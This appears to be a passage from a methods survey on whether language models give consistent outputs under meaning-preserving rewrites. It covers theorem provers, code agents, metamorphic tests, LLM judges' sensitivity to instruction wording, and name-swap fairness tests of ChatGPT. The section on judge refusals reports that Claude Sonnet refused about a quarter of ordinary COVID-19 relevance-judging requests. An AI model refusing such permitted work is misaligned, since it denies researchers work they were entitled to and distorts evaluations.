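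The researchers also averaged over the class in a sense, by spreading the attempts over several rewrites. On the test half, with 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 66.8% of the problems using only the original wording and 68.8% when the attempts were divided among eight rewrites. The researchers prove that, with this method, the success probabilities for equivalent theorems converge as the numbers of rewrites and attempts per rewrite grow without limit. But in that limit the model is certain to succeed if it has any chance on any of the rewrites, so the proof doesn't guarantee equal probabilities for a realistic number of attempts.

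### Why a tractable set gives a lower bound

Nobody can list all the statements equivalent to a theorem, so Olejniczak and colleagues test only those that a chosen set of tactics can reach. As with testing four rotations out of 24 option orders, a failure on the tested statements is also a failure on the full class, and the largest difference among them is a lower bound on the largest difference in that class. miniF2F-rw also requires a proof of equivalence for each pair, and the researchers found most of these proofs with fixed tactics and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Pairs whose equivalence is hard to prove are therefore less likely to be in the set, which is another reason to expect larger differences outside it.

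The researchers also describe the observed variance as a lower bound, but the argument does not hold for averages such as this. Suppose a theorem has ten equivalent versions, and a model's success probability is 0.5 on one and 0.9 on the other nine. A tester who tries the first version and one other will find a difference of 0.4, which is also the largest in the full class. But the variance is 0.04 over those two versions and 0.014 over all ten. An average flip rate from a tractable set may also be higher or lower than the rate over the full class.

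### Renaming variables and rewriting code

Renaming variables is one of the simplest rewrites of a program, since it doesn't change how the code runs. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used it on CruxEval, a benchmark in which a model reads a short Python function and predicts its output for a given input. They replaced all the names with common names from other projects, which seldom fitted the context, and ran each new program to confirm that its output was unchanged. This confirms equivalence only for that input, which is enough for this task.

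Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.24% to 98.37%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. GPT-5.2's large drop may not show a failure of invariance, because in another experiment in the same study it scored only 76.17% on the original programs, without any renaming, when the researchers added instructions about data types and error messages to the prompt.

GPT-5.2's accuracy was thus close to 76% both with the original names under one prompt and with new names under another. The 99% on the unchanged benchmark is the outlier. The model may have seen those exact texts in training, or the runs may have differed in something other than the wording. Rerunning the original programs under the original prompt would provide the repeat baseline needed to check the second explanation. Until that is done, the 23-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of variable names.

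*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline in a test of coding agents, which are models that search and edit a whole software project over many steps. The agents had to fix 54 real software issues from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers used 14 kinds of rewrite, including swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming variables to synonyms and adding code that never runs. They applied each kind separately to three projects and ran almost 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They note that this does not prove equivalence, because a change in behaviour that no test covers would go unnoticed.

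For each issue, an agent ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The single run per version is deliberate. Suppose a tester can afford R runs and makes K on each version. If σ² is the variance in success probability between versions and ν is the average variance due to the agent's own randomness, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

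This is smallest when K = 1, since a run on a new version samples both kinds of variation. But with K = 1, the tester cannot tell which version caused a failure.

The researchers tested four models, each with two different programs for running the agent, on both benchmarks. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and in six of them the drop was statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 issues accounted for about two thirds of it. For single issues, 20 runs of each kind are too few to detect a difference of less than about 25 points, and 14 of the 432 comparisons were significant, no more than chance could produce at the 5% level.

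The results also depended on the program that ran the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, so invariance measured for a model in one system may not hold in another. Even among successful runs on this benchmark, the rewrites raised the cost in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%.

Two programs that behave the same can differ in how hard they are for an agent to repair. Some of the rewrites added unused code containing a keyword from the issue, so that a search for the keyword led to the wrong places. A human programmer would also take longer to find the fault. A test can reasonably require an agent to still fix the issue, but not to do so in the same number of steps. Some agents noticed the odd code, and one found the rewrites in the project's history and reversed them before making its repair.

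## Experiments with sampled rewordings

Nobody can prove that two freely worded English texts mean the same thing, so most tests of rewording use a sample of rewrites. Researchers generate the rewrites with a program or another language model, which allows hundreds of thousands of tests. The resulting count of differences includes real failures, but also differences caused by faulty rewrites, scoring errors and randomness in the tested model's output.

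### Half a million tests on three models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature and found 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. The rewrites changed the input texts but not the instructions.

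*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example from a related model, GPT-4o. A passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't answer this, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". When the program added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o replied "cirque".

On average, 18% of the tests failed. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It ranged from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relations, and it varied even more between rewrites:

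| Rewrite | Expected output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, the same input again | Same | 10% |
| Change the capitalization | Same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Insert words | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Replace characters at random | Same | 23% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two names in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

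The rewrites with the two highest rates should change the output, so those rates do not measure invariance. If Ann is Bob's mother, swapping the names should turn "mother" into "child". The 18% average therefore combines cases where a model wrongly changed its answer with cases where it wrongly kept it.

The first row is in effect a repeat baseline, and its failure rate is high. Inserting words, which the researchers tested on nearly the same mix of tasks, failed only 7 percentage points more often than changing nothing. The other rows are harder to compare with the baseline because, for tasks with two input texts, the program often rewrote each text separately and then both together. This gives more weight to the two tasks with the lowest failure rates.

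Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. They reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times and found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. But a test can fail repeatedly even if the rewording has no effect, because when a model gives many different answers to the same question, its answers will differ between almost any two runs. To separate the two causes, they would have had to compare these failure rates with those for two runs of the original input.

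### Which alarms were false

The researchers checked 967 of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be genuine and 38% to be false alarms. They sampled three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure count as much as common ones in these percentages. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% for individual relations and tasks.

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One program that imitated spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reader may no longer understand. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs, which counted two answers as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because this method did not recognize that two ways of saying the answer is unknown were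 equivalent. In the relation-naming task, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Rerunning a test does not expose a faulty rewrite. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewrites, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine failures. A rewrite that changes the question's meaning reliably changes the answer too, so the most repeatable failures deserve a wording check first.

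Automatic filters can remove some bad rewrites. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for a single classification task. Their first filter checked whether the original and the rewrite entailed each other, using the lower of the two entailment probabilities. A second filter rejected rewrites that were much less predictable to a language model than the original. Human annotators agreed that most accepted rewrites preserved the correct label.

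In one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair gets an entailment score of 0.65 even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A sentiment classifier would be right to give the two sentences different labels. A tester who uses this filter should have people check pairs close to the acceptance threshold.

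### Are larger models more stable?

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models depend more on wording than smaller ones do. The researchers gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics, each in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, reordered, lengthened, shortened, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and contrasted with another scenario. They call the models agents, but each model only wrote one solution to each version.

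Each solution's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference solution. A response counted as stable if its score was within 0.05 of the score for the original problem. The table compares the two model sizes in each of three families.

| Family | Stable responses, smaller model | Stable responses, larger model | Average score change, smaller | Average score change, larger |
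|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405 billion parameters) | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion) | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 (30 and 235 billion) | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |

Only the Qwen3 pair fits the researchers' conclusion on both measures. In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model was more stable on both, and in the Hermes pair, the two measures give conflicting results. The paper does not list the difference within any of these three pairs as statistically significant.

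The experiment also cannot separate the effect of wording from chance, because each model answered each version once at temperature 0.7, a setting at which repeated answers often differ. The percentages correspond to 152 responses per model (19 problems in eight versions), so they include the contrast version, which the researchers describe as altering the meaning. The score is based on resemblance to the reference, so a solution with the right steps and the wrong final number can score almost as high as a correct one. The results therefore don't establish whether larger or smaller models are more stable.

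### Two wordings, each judged twice

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used a better-controlled experiment, repeating every wording, to test 25 language models as judges that grade or compare texts. Hua and colleagues had reduced apparent prompt sensitivity by letting a language model score the answers, but that does not show how much the scoring model's own verdicts depend on its instructions.

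The benchmark has 880 items from human-labelled datasets. In 250 of them, the judge decides whether a statement is true. In another 250, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. In a further 250, it chooses which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and in the remaining 130, it chooses the better of two responses. Each task has five wordings of its instruction, and each item comes with two of them. For example, the same statement may come with "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

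Each judge received both wordings twice. The endpoint, or main result, is

Δ = agreement across the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

If the wording has no effect, Δ is zero on average, however noisy the judge is. A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than a rerun does. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings, the expected value of Δ for one item is −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)². With two possible answers, this equals −(p − q)², the negative of the excess disagreement derived earlier.

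Bellibatlu and colleagues averaged Δ over the judges for each task. They ran all but one judge at temperature 0 and excluded judges whose own verdicts were too often inconsistent.

| Task | Judges included | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording changed about 18 in 100 coherence verdicts beyond those that a rerun would change, and 3 to 6 in 100 on the other tasks. Coherence ratings have five possible values instead of two, so they can change in more ways. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average effect shrank to −0.074, about 1.3 times the effect on factuality. Most changes on the five-point scale were by a single point. An office that uses the exact rating should expect the larger effect, while one that only checks whether a text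 scores at least 4 should expect an effect closer to the smaller one.

A judge could get a perfect stability score by always giving the same answer, so the researchers checked how the answers were distributed. No judge came close to doing this. On coherence, every judge used at least four of the five ratings. But stability does not measure accuracy. The best judge matched the human coherence rating on only 45.2% of the items, and a program that always answered 4 would match it on 34.8%.

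The researchers also compared three sizes of Qwen3. On relevance, Δ was −0.032 with 8 billion parameters, −0.004 with 14 billion and −0.036 with 32 billion, so size did not predict stability here either.

### How noise hides sensitivity

The judges differed greatly in how often they agreed with themselves. On coherence, the published results include these four:

| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Δ |
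|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek changed its rating on 38.4% of the items when the wording changed, and Claude Haiku on 20.8%. DeepSeek also changed its rating on 33.0% of repeats with identical wording, even at temperature 0, while Haiku did so on only 0.2%. Subtracting these repeat rates leaves an effect of 5.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 20.6 for Haiku, which is almost four times as large. Without the repeat baseline, DeepSeek would have looked much more sensitive to wording than Haiku.

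This doesn't show that DeepSeek's underlying judgment is less sensitive, because randomness can make the same sensitivity look much smaller. In the earlier benefits example, a rewrite lowered one applicant's probability of ELIGIBLE from 0.55 to 0.45. For that case, Δ is −1 if the assistant always gives its most probable verdict, but averages only −0.01 if it samples from these probabilities.

The small Δ is still correct for someone who will run the noisy judge only once, because the wording adds little to the disagreement that already exists. Measuring how far the wording moves the judge's probabilities requires more repeats. Yagubyan (2026), cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, ran each evaluation fifty times and compared the majority verdicts. Switching to an equivalent instruction changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, though the study covered only two judges from one provider.

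The same judge can also become noisier in a different system. The researchers ran Claude Haiku again through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Δ shrank from −0.206 to −0.124 even though the ratings had become less reliable. A tester should therefore measure a judge in the system where people will use it and report both agreement rates alongside Δ.

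### The 0.90 bar

Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded a judge's result on a task if the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. They call this a readability bar, and it removed 11 of the 98 results. They chose it after a pilot in which a wrong setting had lowered self-agreement to 0.864 and hidden the effect of wording.

The bar introduces its own bias because self-agreement is part of the formula for Δ. A judge that by chance agrees with itself unusually often in one sample is more likely to pass the bar and also has a more negative Δ. The bar also removes noisy judges, whose Δ values tend to be closer to zero. On coherence, it excludes every DeepSeek and Zhipu model in the experiment, so the average of −0.181 does not cover those two developers.

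The researchers therefore repeated the calculation without the bar. The average for coherence became −0.158 and the average for preference −0.042, while factuality stayed at −0.057. Relevance moved the other way, to −0.039, because the bar had excluded a result of −0.158 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order of the four tasks stayed the same, so the bar affects the size of the coherence effect more than the overall finding.

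Claude Sonnet's relevance result also shows why testers have to record missing verdicts. The items came from a collection of COVID-19 research, and Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests. Among the rest, 32.7% of its answers to one wording had no readable verdict, compared with 12.2% for the other. The researchers counted unreadable answers as disagreement but excluded refusals. Agreement across the wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what the refused verdicts would have been. Much of the apparent change in Sonnet's judgment was therefore a difference in whether it answered and in what form.

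### Why items and judges come in clusters

In the relevance task, each item appears twice with the passages in opposite orders, so 250 items produce 500 rows. A confusing item may cause disagreement in both of its rows, so the judgments can contain much less independent evidence than the same number made on separate items. To allow for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues bootstrapped by item. They drew 250 items at random with replacement, kept all the judgments on each item together, and recalculated Δ. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

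The items overlap, because all 250 relevance items come from 50 topics. The researchers repeated the analysis with whole topics or source documents as the unit, and their conclusions did not change.

Judges from one developer may also share training data and methods, and seven of the 25 came from Alibaba. The researchers therefore grouped the judges by developer when calculating the uncertainty of the average. If J is the number of judges, G the number of developers, dⱼ the Δ of judge j, and d̄ their average, the standard error is

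SE = (1/J) √[ G/(G − 1) · Σ over developers (Σ over that developer's judges (dⱼ − d̄))² ]

Grouping by developer adds up the deviations within each developer before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. On coherence, all four of Meta's models lost more than average (0.220 to 0.332), and all three of Mistral's lost less (0.086 to 0.126). These seven results are weaker evidence about judges in general than seven unrelated results would be. Across the four tasks, grouping by developer made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large.

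The researchers tested whether the average loss exceeded 0.02, which they had declared the smallest effect of practical importance. A test against zero would be too easy to pass, since two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. The table gives the p-values before and after the Holm correction, which allows for testing four tasks at once.

| Task | Average Δ | Standard error by developer | p-value | Corrected p-value |
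|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | 0.026 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |
| Factuality | −0.057 | 0.012 | 0.0076 | 0.023 |
| Preference | −0.045 | 0.012 | 0.0416 | 0.083 |
| Relevance | −0.034 | 0.010 | 0.1055 | 0.106 |

Only coherence and factuality pass. The paper labels the first set of p-values as corrected, but they match an uncorrected calculation, and only the second set is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that preference fails. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.02 after seeing the first full judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

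Failing this test does not show that preference and relevance judgments are stable. The same caution applies to rankings of individual judges, because 36 of the 87 included results came from samples too small to reliably detect an effect of the size reported.

### Do the two instructions ask the same thing?

*JudgeSense* used a program to check that both instructions in each wording pair asked for the same set of answers, that YES meant the same thing in both, and that both used vocabulary belonging to the task. No independent person or model rated the pairs as equivalent. The researchers discarded an earlier check by language models because those models had seen the rules used to write the pairs.

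Each task has only ten pairs, so readers can partly judge for themselves whether the pairs are equivalent. The coherence instructions all ask for a rating from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent) and differ in little more than phrases such as "rate the coherence" and "score this text's coherence". It is hard to argue that these call for different ratings, so a difference in meaning is a poor explanation for the largest effect. The preference instructions are less clearly equivalent, since a "stronger" response might not be the "better" one.

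The small number of instruction pairs also limits the conclusions. Adding more items would make the estimates for these wordings more precise but would reveal nothing about other wordings. Because each item appeared with only one pair of instructions, the experiment cannot show which instruction is most stable. An instruction might seem to perform better only because its items were easier.

The researchers withdrew the first version of the benchmark because of errors that had looked like properties of the models:

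- Its 75 items were written into the program, although the paper said they came from established benchmarks.
- The correct text always came first in the comparison tasks, so a judge that always answered A would have looked perfect.
- One factuality instruction asked whether the response contained errors, so NO meant that it was correct. The scoring program counted a judge that correctly answered YES to one instruction and NO to the other as inconsistent.

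The reversed instruction was noticeable because it produced nearly the same flip rate for every judge. When models that otherwise differ all appear to fail equally often, the test itself may be faulty. The researchers also withdrew their earlier conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They had based it on three models by one developer. With 25 judges, the differences between models were about as large as those between tasks.

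The rebuilt benchmark had new errors at first. In one draft, the choice of instructions revealed the correct answer. The researchers found such problems by asking how well programs with no understanding would score, such as one that always picks the longer text. In the final version, these programs do no better than chance.

### Five wordings that people compared

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did ask people to compare the instructions. They used five models as judges on 12 datasets, with one original instruction for each kind of judgment and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus. Three annotators rated how far each pair of instructions asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. The two experiments complement each other:

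| | Bellibatlu and colleagues | Subasic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 25 | 5 |
| Wordings per item | 2 | 5 |
| Check of equivalence | Program checks the form of the instructions | Three people rate each pair |
| Repeat baseline | Both wordings repeated for every item | Five runs on 100 samples per model |
| Main measure | Agreement minus repeat agreement | Fleiss' kappa |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. It was 0.89 when the researchers repeated the same instruction at a temperature close to zero. Across the five wordings, it was 0.24 according to the paper's text but averaged 0.40 in its main table, and the paper does not explain the difference. With either figure, the drop is much larger than *JudgeSense* found on tasks with two possible answers.

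Differences in meaning between the wordings may explain part of the gap. One pair asks "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" A response that takes some effort to follow may be understandable but not easy to comprehend, so a careful judge could answer yes to the first and no to the second. An average rating of 76 does not rule out such pairs. The researchers could have tested this by reporting kappa separately for the pairs that people rated closest to identical.

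Fleiss' kappa counts a change from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale as complete disagreement, the same as a change from 1 to 10. Like Cohen's kappa, it can also be low when nearly every item gets the same answer. A single repeat baseline per model hides differences between tasks, which were large in *JudgeSense*. A judge that is unusually noisy on one task would appear sensitive to wording there.

The researchers asked ten people to rate 650 items under the same paraphrased instructions, and these ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. They therefore argue that models depend more on wording than people do. But they describe the human figures as normalized to a range of 0 to 1, and kappa normally runs from −1 to 1. If they rescaled kappa to fit that range, 0.80 would be 0.60 on the usual scale, and the gap between people and models would be smaller.

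Changes in individual verdicts did not always change how the models ranked. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed (τ = 1). For questions with a reference answer, τ was only 0.18, although individual verdicts on such questions had been among the more consistent. This is probably because the four models were about equally accurate, so a few changed verdicts out of 100 were enough to reorder them.

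The researchers recommend combining the scores from several wordings. The best method they tested kept only items on which more than half of the wordings gave the same score. On three datasets, its correlations with human ratings were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the plain average of all five scores. But the method discards items without a majority score, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average score for those items, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so the method beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. They did not compare the method with asking the same question five times in the same words, so the results don't show whether different wordings help more than extra runs.

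### Average change and worst case

An average over rewordings measures something different from the gap between the best and worst rewording. The best-known early figure is a worst case from FormatSpread, a 2023 method by Sclar and colleagues that varies a prompt's formatting and reports the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks. The models were from 2023, and rigid answer matching may explain part of such gaps.

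The gap between the best and worst formats also grows with the number of formats tested. Suppose a model's accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, two random formats differ by 3.4 points, the best and worst of ten differ by 9.2 points, and the best and worst of a hundred differ by 15 points. A tester who reports a spread therefore needs to state how many formats were tested, and should also run a single format that many times to see how much of the spread comes from chance.

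A targeted search finds even more failures. Chen and Besenk first measured which words most influenced a classifier's decision, then changed those words. This produced 2.3 times as many failures that passed their filter as simpler methods did. Such a search is useful for finding errors to repair, or when one bad decision could do serious harm. But it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewordings will cause a failure, because it picks the most damaging ones.

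Newer models still have this problem. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of the variance in a model's performance to changes that preserve meaning. The size of this effect in percentage points depends on how much the model's scores vary overall. If their standard deviation is 2 points, half of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points; if it is 20, half corresponds to about 14.

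### When the model has trained on the tested rewrites

If a developer trains a model on the failures from such tests, the same tests become less informative. A model trained on "EUR 1200" paired with "€1,200" may learn this pair without learning to ignore other harmless differences. Models can also be trained on test material by accident. *JudgeSense* publishes all twenty of its instructions, so later models may have been trained on them. Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered suspiciously well when the input was badly garbled, and they suspect that the original texts were in the training data.

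New cases alone do not solve this problem. Suppose the developer of the benefits assistant trains it to give the same verdict when the applicant's name changes, using 30 of the 50 names on the office's list. The conclusion from a low flip rate then depends on what the test includes:

| Test inputs | What a low flip rate supports |
|---|---|
| Training cases with training names | The assistant has learned these pairs |
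| New cases with training names | It treats these 30 names alike |
| New cases with the other 20 names | It treats unfamiliar names alike too |
| New cases with a kind of rewrite left out of training | The training also made it more stable under other rewrites |

For the last row, the developer has to hold out whole families of rewrites, such as every change of format or every change of order, because a single held-out rewrite may be nearly the same as one used in training. For example, the catalogue by Cho and colleagues lists replacing words, nouns and verbs with synonyms as three separate relations, but a model trained on the first has in effect been trained on the other two. The developer also has to choose the held-out families before training, because choosing them after seeing the results could favour rewrites that happened to improve.

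Subasic and colleagues similarly tested a small classifier that predicts whether a judge needs to see more than one wording. On the main test set, the classifier recognized 69.4% of the items for which one wording was enough, compared with 66.2% on judge instructions that were absent from its training data. The small drop suggests that the classifier had learned more than the particular instructions in its training set, but it doesn't show whether a judge can learn to be more consistent.

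Faulty pairs do more harm when a developer trains on them. Cho and colleagues suggest that some false alarms matter less if the failures feed an automatic training process. But a model that learns to give "great" and "superb" the same sentiment score may get worse at a task that depends on the difference, so the developer has to run the sensitivity controls again after training.

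## Evidence from deployed systems and realistic user messages

Usage logs from a deployed system record messages in users' own words, but they almost never contain both members of an equivalent pair. If Maria Keller asks the benefits assistant about her case, the log contains her message and one answer, but no identically worded message from an Amina Yusuf in the same circumstances. A researcher can either compare different users and adjust for what they asked, or write the missing message and run the model on it.

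### Comparing different users

Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups use the assistant. In group A, 800 have simple cases and 200 have complicated ones, while group B has 500 of each. The assistant approves 70% of simple cases and 40% of complicated cases in both groups. Overall, it approves 64% of group A and 55% of group B, although it treats the same kind of case alike. To remove the effect of the mix, the tester compares the groups within each kind of case s and then averages:

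adjusted difference = Σ w(s) [r_A(s) − r_B(s)]

Here r_A(s) and r_B(s) are the approval rates and w(s) is the weight given to each kind of case. In this example the adjusted difference is zero.

The adjustment covers only features that the log records and the tester thinks to include. It can also remove too much. If people in one group write shorter messages and the assistant rejects short messages more often, adjusting for length removes the gap from the results even though those people still get more rejections. Whether to adjust for length depends on whether the office has declared short and long messages equivalent when they contain the same facts.

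Outsiders usually can't do this analysis because the provider holds the logs. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that providers disclose whom their models serve, or at least enough information for external researchers to study how development decisions affect fairness.

### Swapping the user's name in ChatGPT

Writing the missing message avoids the adjustment because only the feature being tested changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same method in a 2004 social science experiment and found that fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

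Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, applied the same design to private ChatGPT messages from OpenAI's own data. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of them now old. "First-person fairness" means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people an institution uses it to rank.

Their data came from ChatGPT Plus subscribers between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. After a program removed personal details, a language model checked about 11.4 million prompts against a list of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter. About 30% fitted one of the tasks, and the researchers kept 1.1 million prompts. They used only the first message of each chat. Nobody can replay a whole chat under another name, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

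ChatGPT could get a user's name from its Memory feature, which stores notes such as "User's name is Ashley", or from a profile the user wrote. At the time, it had access to the name in about 15% of users' chats. The researchers inserted names both ways. They used 30 names to compare women and men, and 320 to compare racial groups as well. For each prompt, they generated answers for two randomly chosen names from each group.

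GPT-4o then compared the answers, so people did not have to read the private messages. The researchers gave it the prompt, two answers and the names of the two groups being compared, but not which group had received which answer. It had to decide whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or neither. The researchers presented each pair in both orders. Earlier instructions had revealed which group received which answer. With those instructions, GPT-4o labelled nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups.

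### Subtracting the reverse stereotype

One public prompt asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each reading half the time, whatever the user's name. If we pair a response to a woman's name with a response to a man's, then in 25% of pairs the woman will get the education projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones.

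If p is the probability of the education reading for a woman's name and q the probability for a man's, and the rater labels every such pair, the net score is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

Chance adds equally to both rates and cancels out, so the score needs no separate repeat baseline. The score is also more sensitive to small shifts than the excess disagreement (p − q)² from earlier sections.

On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Across the 66 tasks, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones for GPT-4o-mini. The two rates would have been equal if names had made no difference, so the effect was real, although few individual users would notice it. The final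 versions of four models scored roughly 3 to 12 times lower than versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o-mini's answers showed no significant difference between groups in quality, including accuracy and clarity.

The researchers also looked for patterns too faint to see in a single pair. They used GPT-4o to propose features that might distinguish the two sets of answers, then to check each feature on tens of thousands of pairs. Ties counted as half, so no difference would have given 50%. GPT-4o judged the answer to the woman's name to be in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs. In pairs of stories, it judged that answer more likely to use female pronouns for the main character 52.7% of the time.

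### Checking the rater against people

These findings depend on GPT-4o's judgment, so the researchers asked crowd workers to rate a sample of answers to public prompts, including 50 pairs for gender. The table compares the average human ratings with GPT-4o's and, for the demographic comparisons, with those of an openly available model.

| Judgment | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same direction, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
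|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% | 0.82 |
| Stereotype, Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% | 0.77 |
| Stereotype, Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% | 0.66 |
| Stereotype, Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% | 0.69 |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% | |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% | |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable. GPT-4o mostly gave lower ratings for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, but this may be partly because it rates racial stereotypes differently from people. The finding about simpler language is weaker still, and Eloundou and colleagues present the feature search as a proof of concept. They conclude that models from other developers did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for most comparisons, but Llama's correlation was twice as high for the Hispanic comparison. With so few pairs,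 chance may explain part of that difference.

The gender sample also covered the whole range of ratings, from strong stereotype to strong reverse stereotype. In ordinary chats, nearly all pairs are rated close to zero, and agreement on clear cases is weaker evidence of agreement on those pairs. Rater errors matter less if they fall equally in both directions, because they also cancel out in the net score.

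### What a signed average hides

Subtracting reverse stereotypes can hide real effects when the tester averages over many prompts. Suppose a woman's name raises the probability of a stereotyped answer by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the name changes the probability on every prompt. Eloundou and colleagues rarely saw prompts where the effect ran against the stereotype, so cancellation probably doesn't explain their low rates, though it might explain low rates in another test.

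A tester can detect such cancellation with two independent pairs of answers per prompt. The tester scores each pair +1 for a forward stereotype, −1 for a reverse one and 0 for neither, then multiplies the two scores. If h is the prompt's net score, the product averages h², which can't be negative. In the example, the average product is 0.04, and its square root gives the typical effect of 0.2. Squaring a single pair's score would not work, because chance differences would also count as positive.

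In medicine, opposite errors can do different kinds of harm. Suppose rewording a message changes the advice for 80 of 1,000 patients. Forty who needed a doctor are now told they can stay at home, and forty who could have stayed at home are told to see a doctor. The share sent to a doctor is unchanged, but the first forty may go without treatment. A tester should report the two kinds of change separately.

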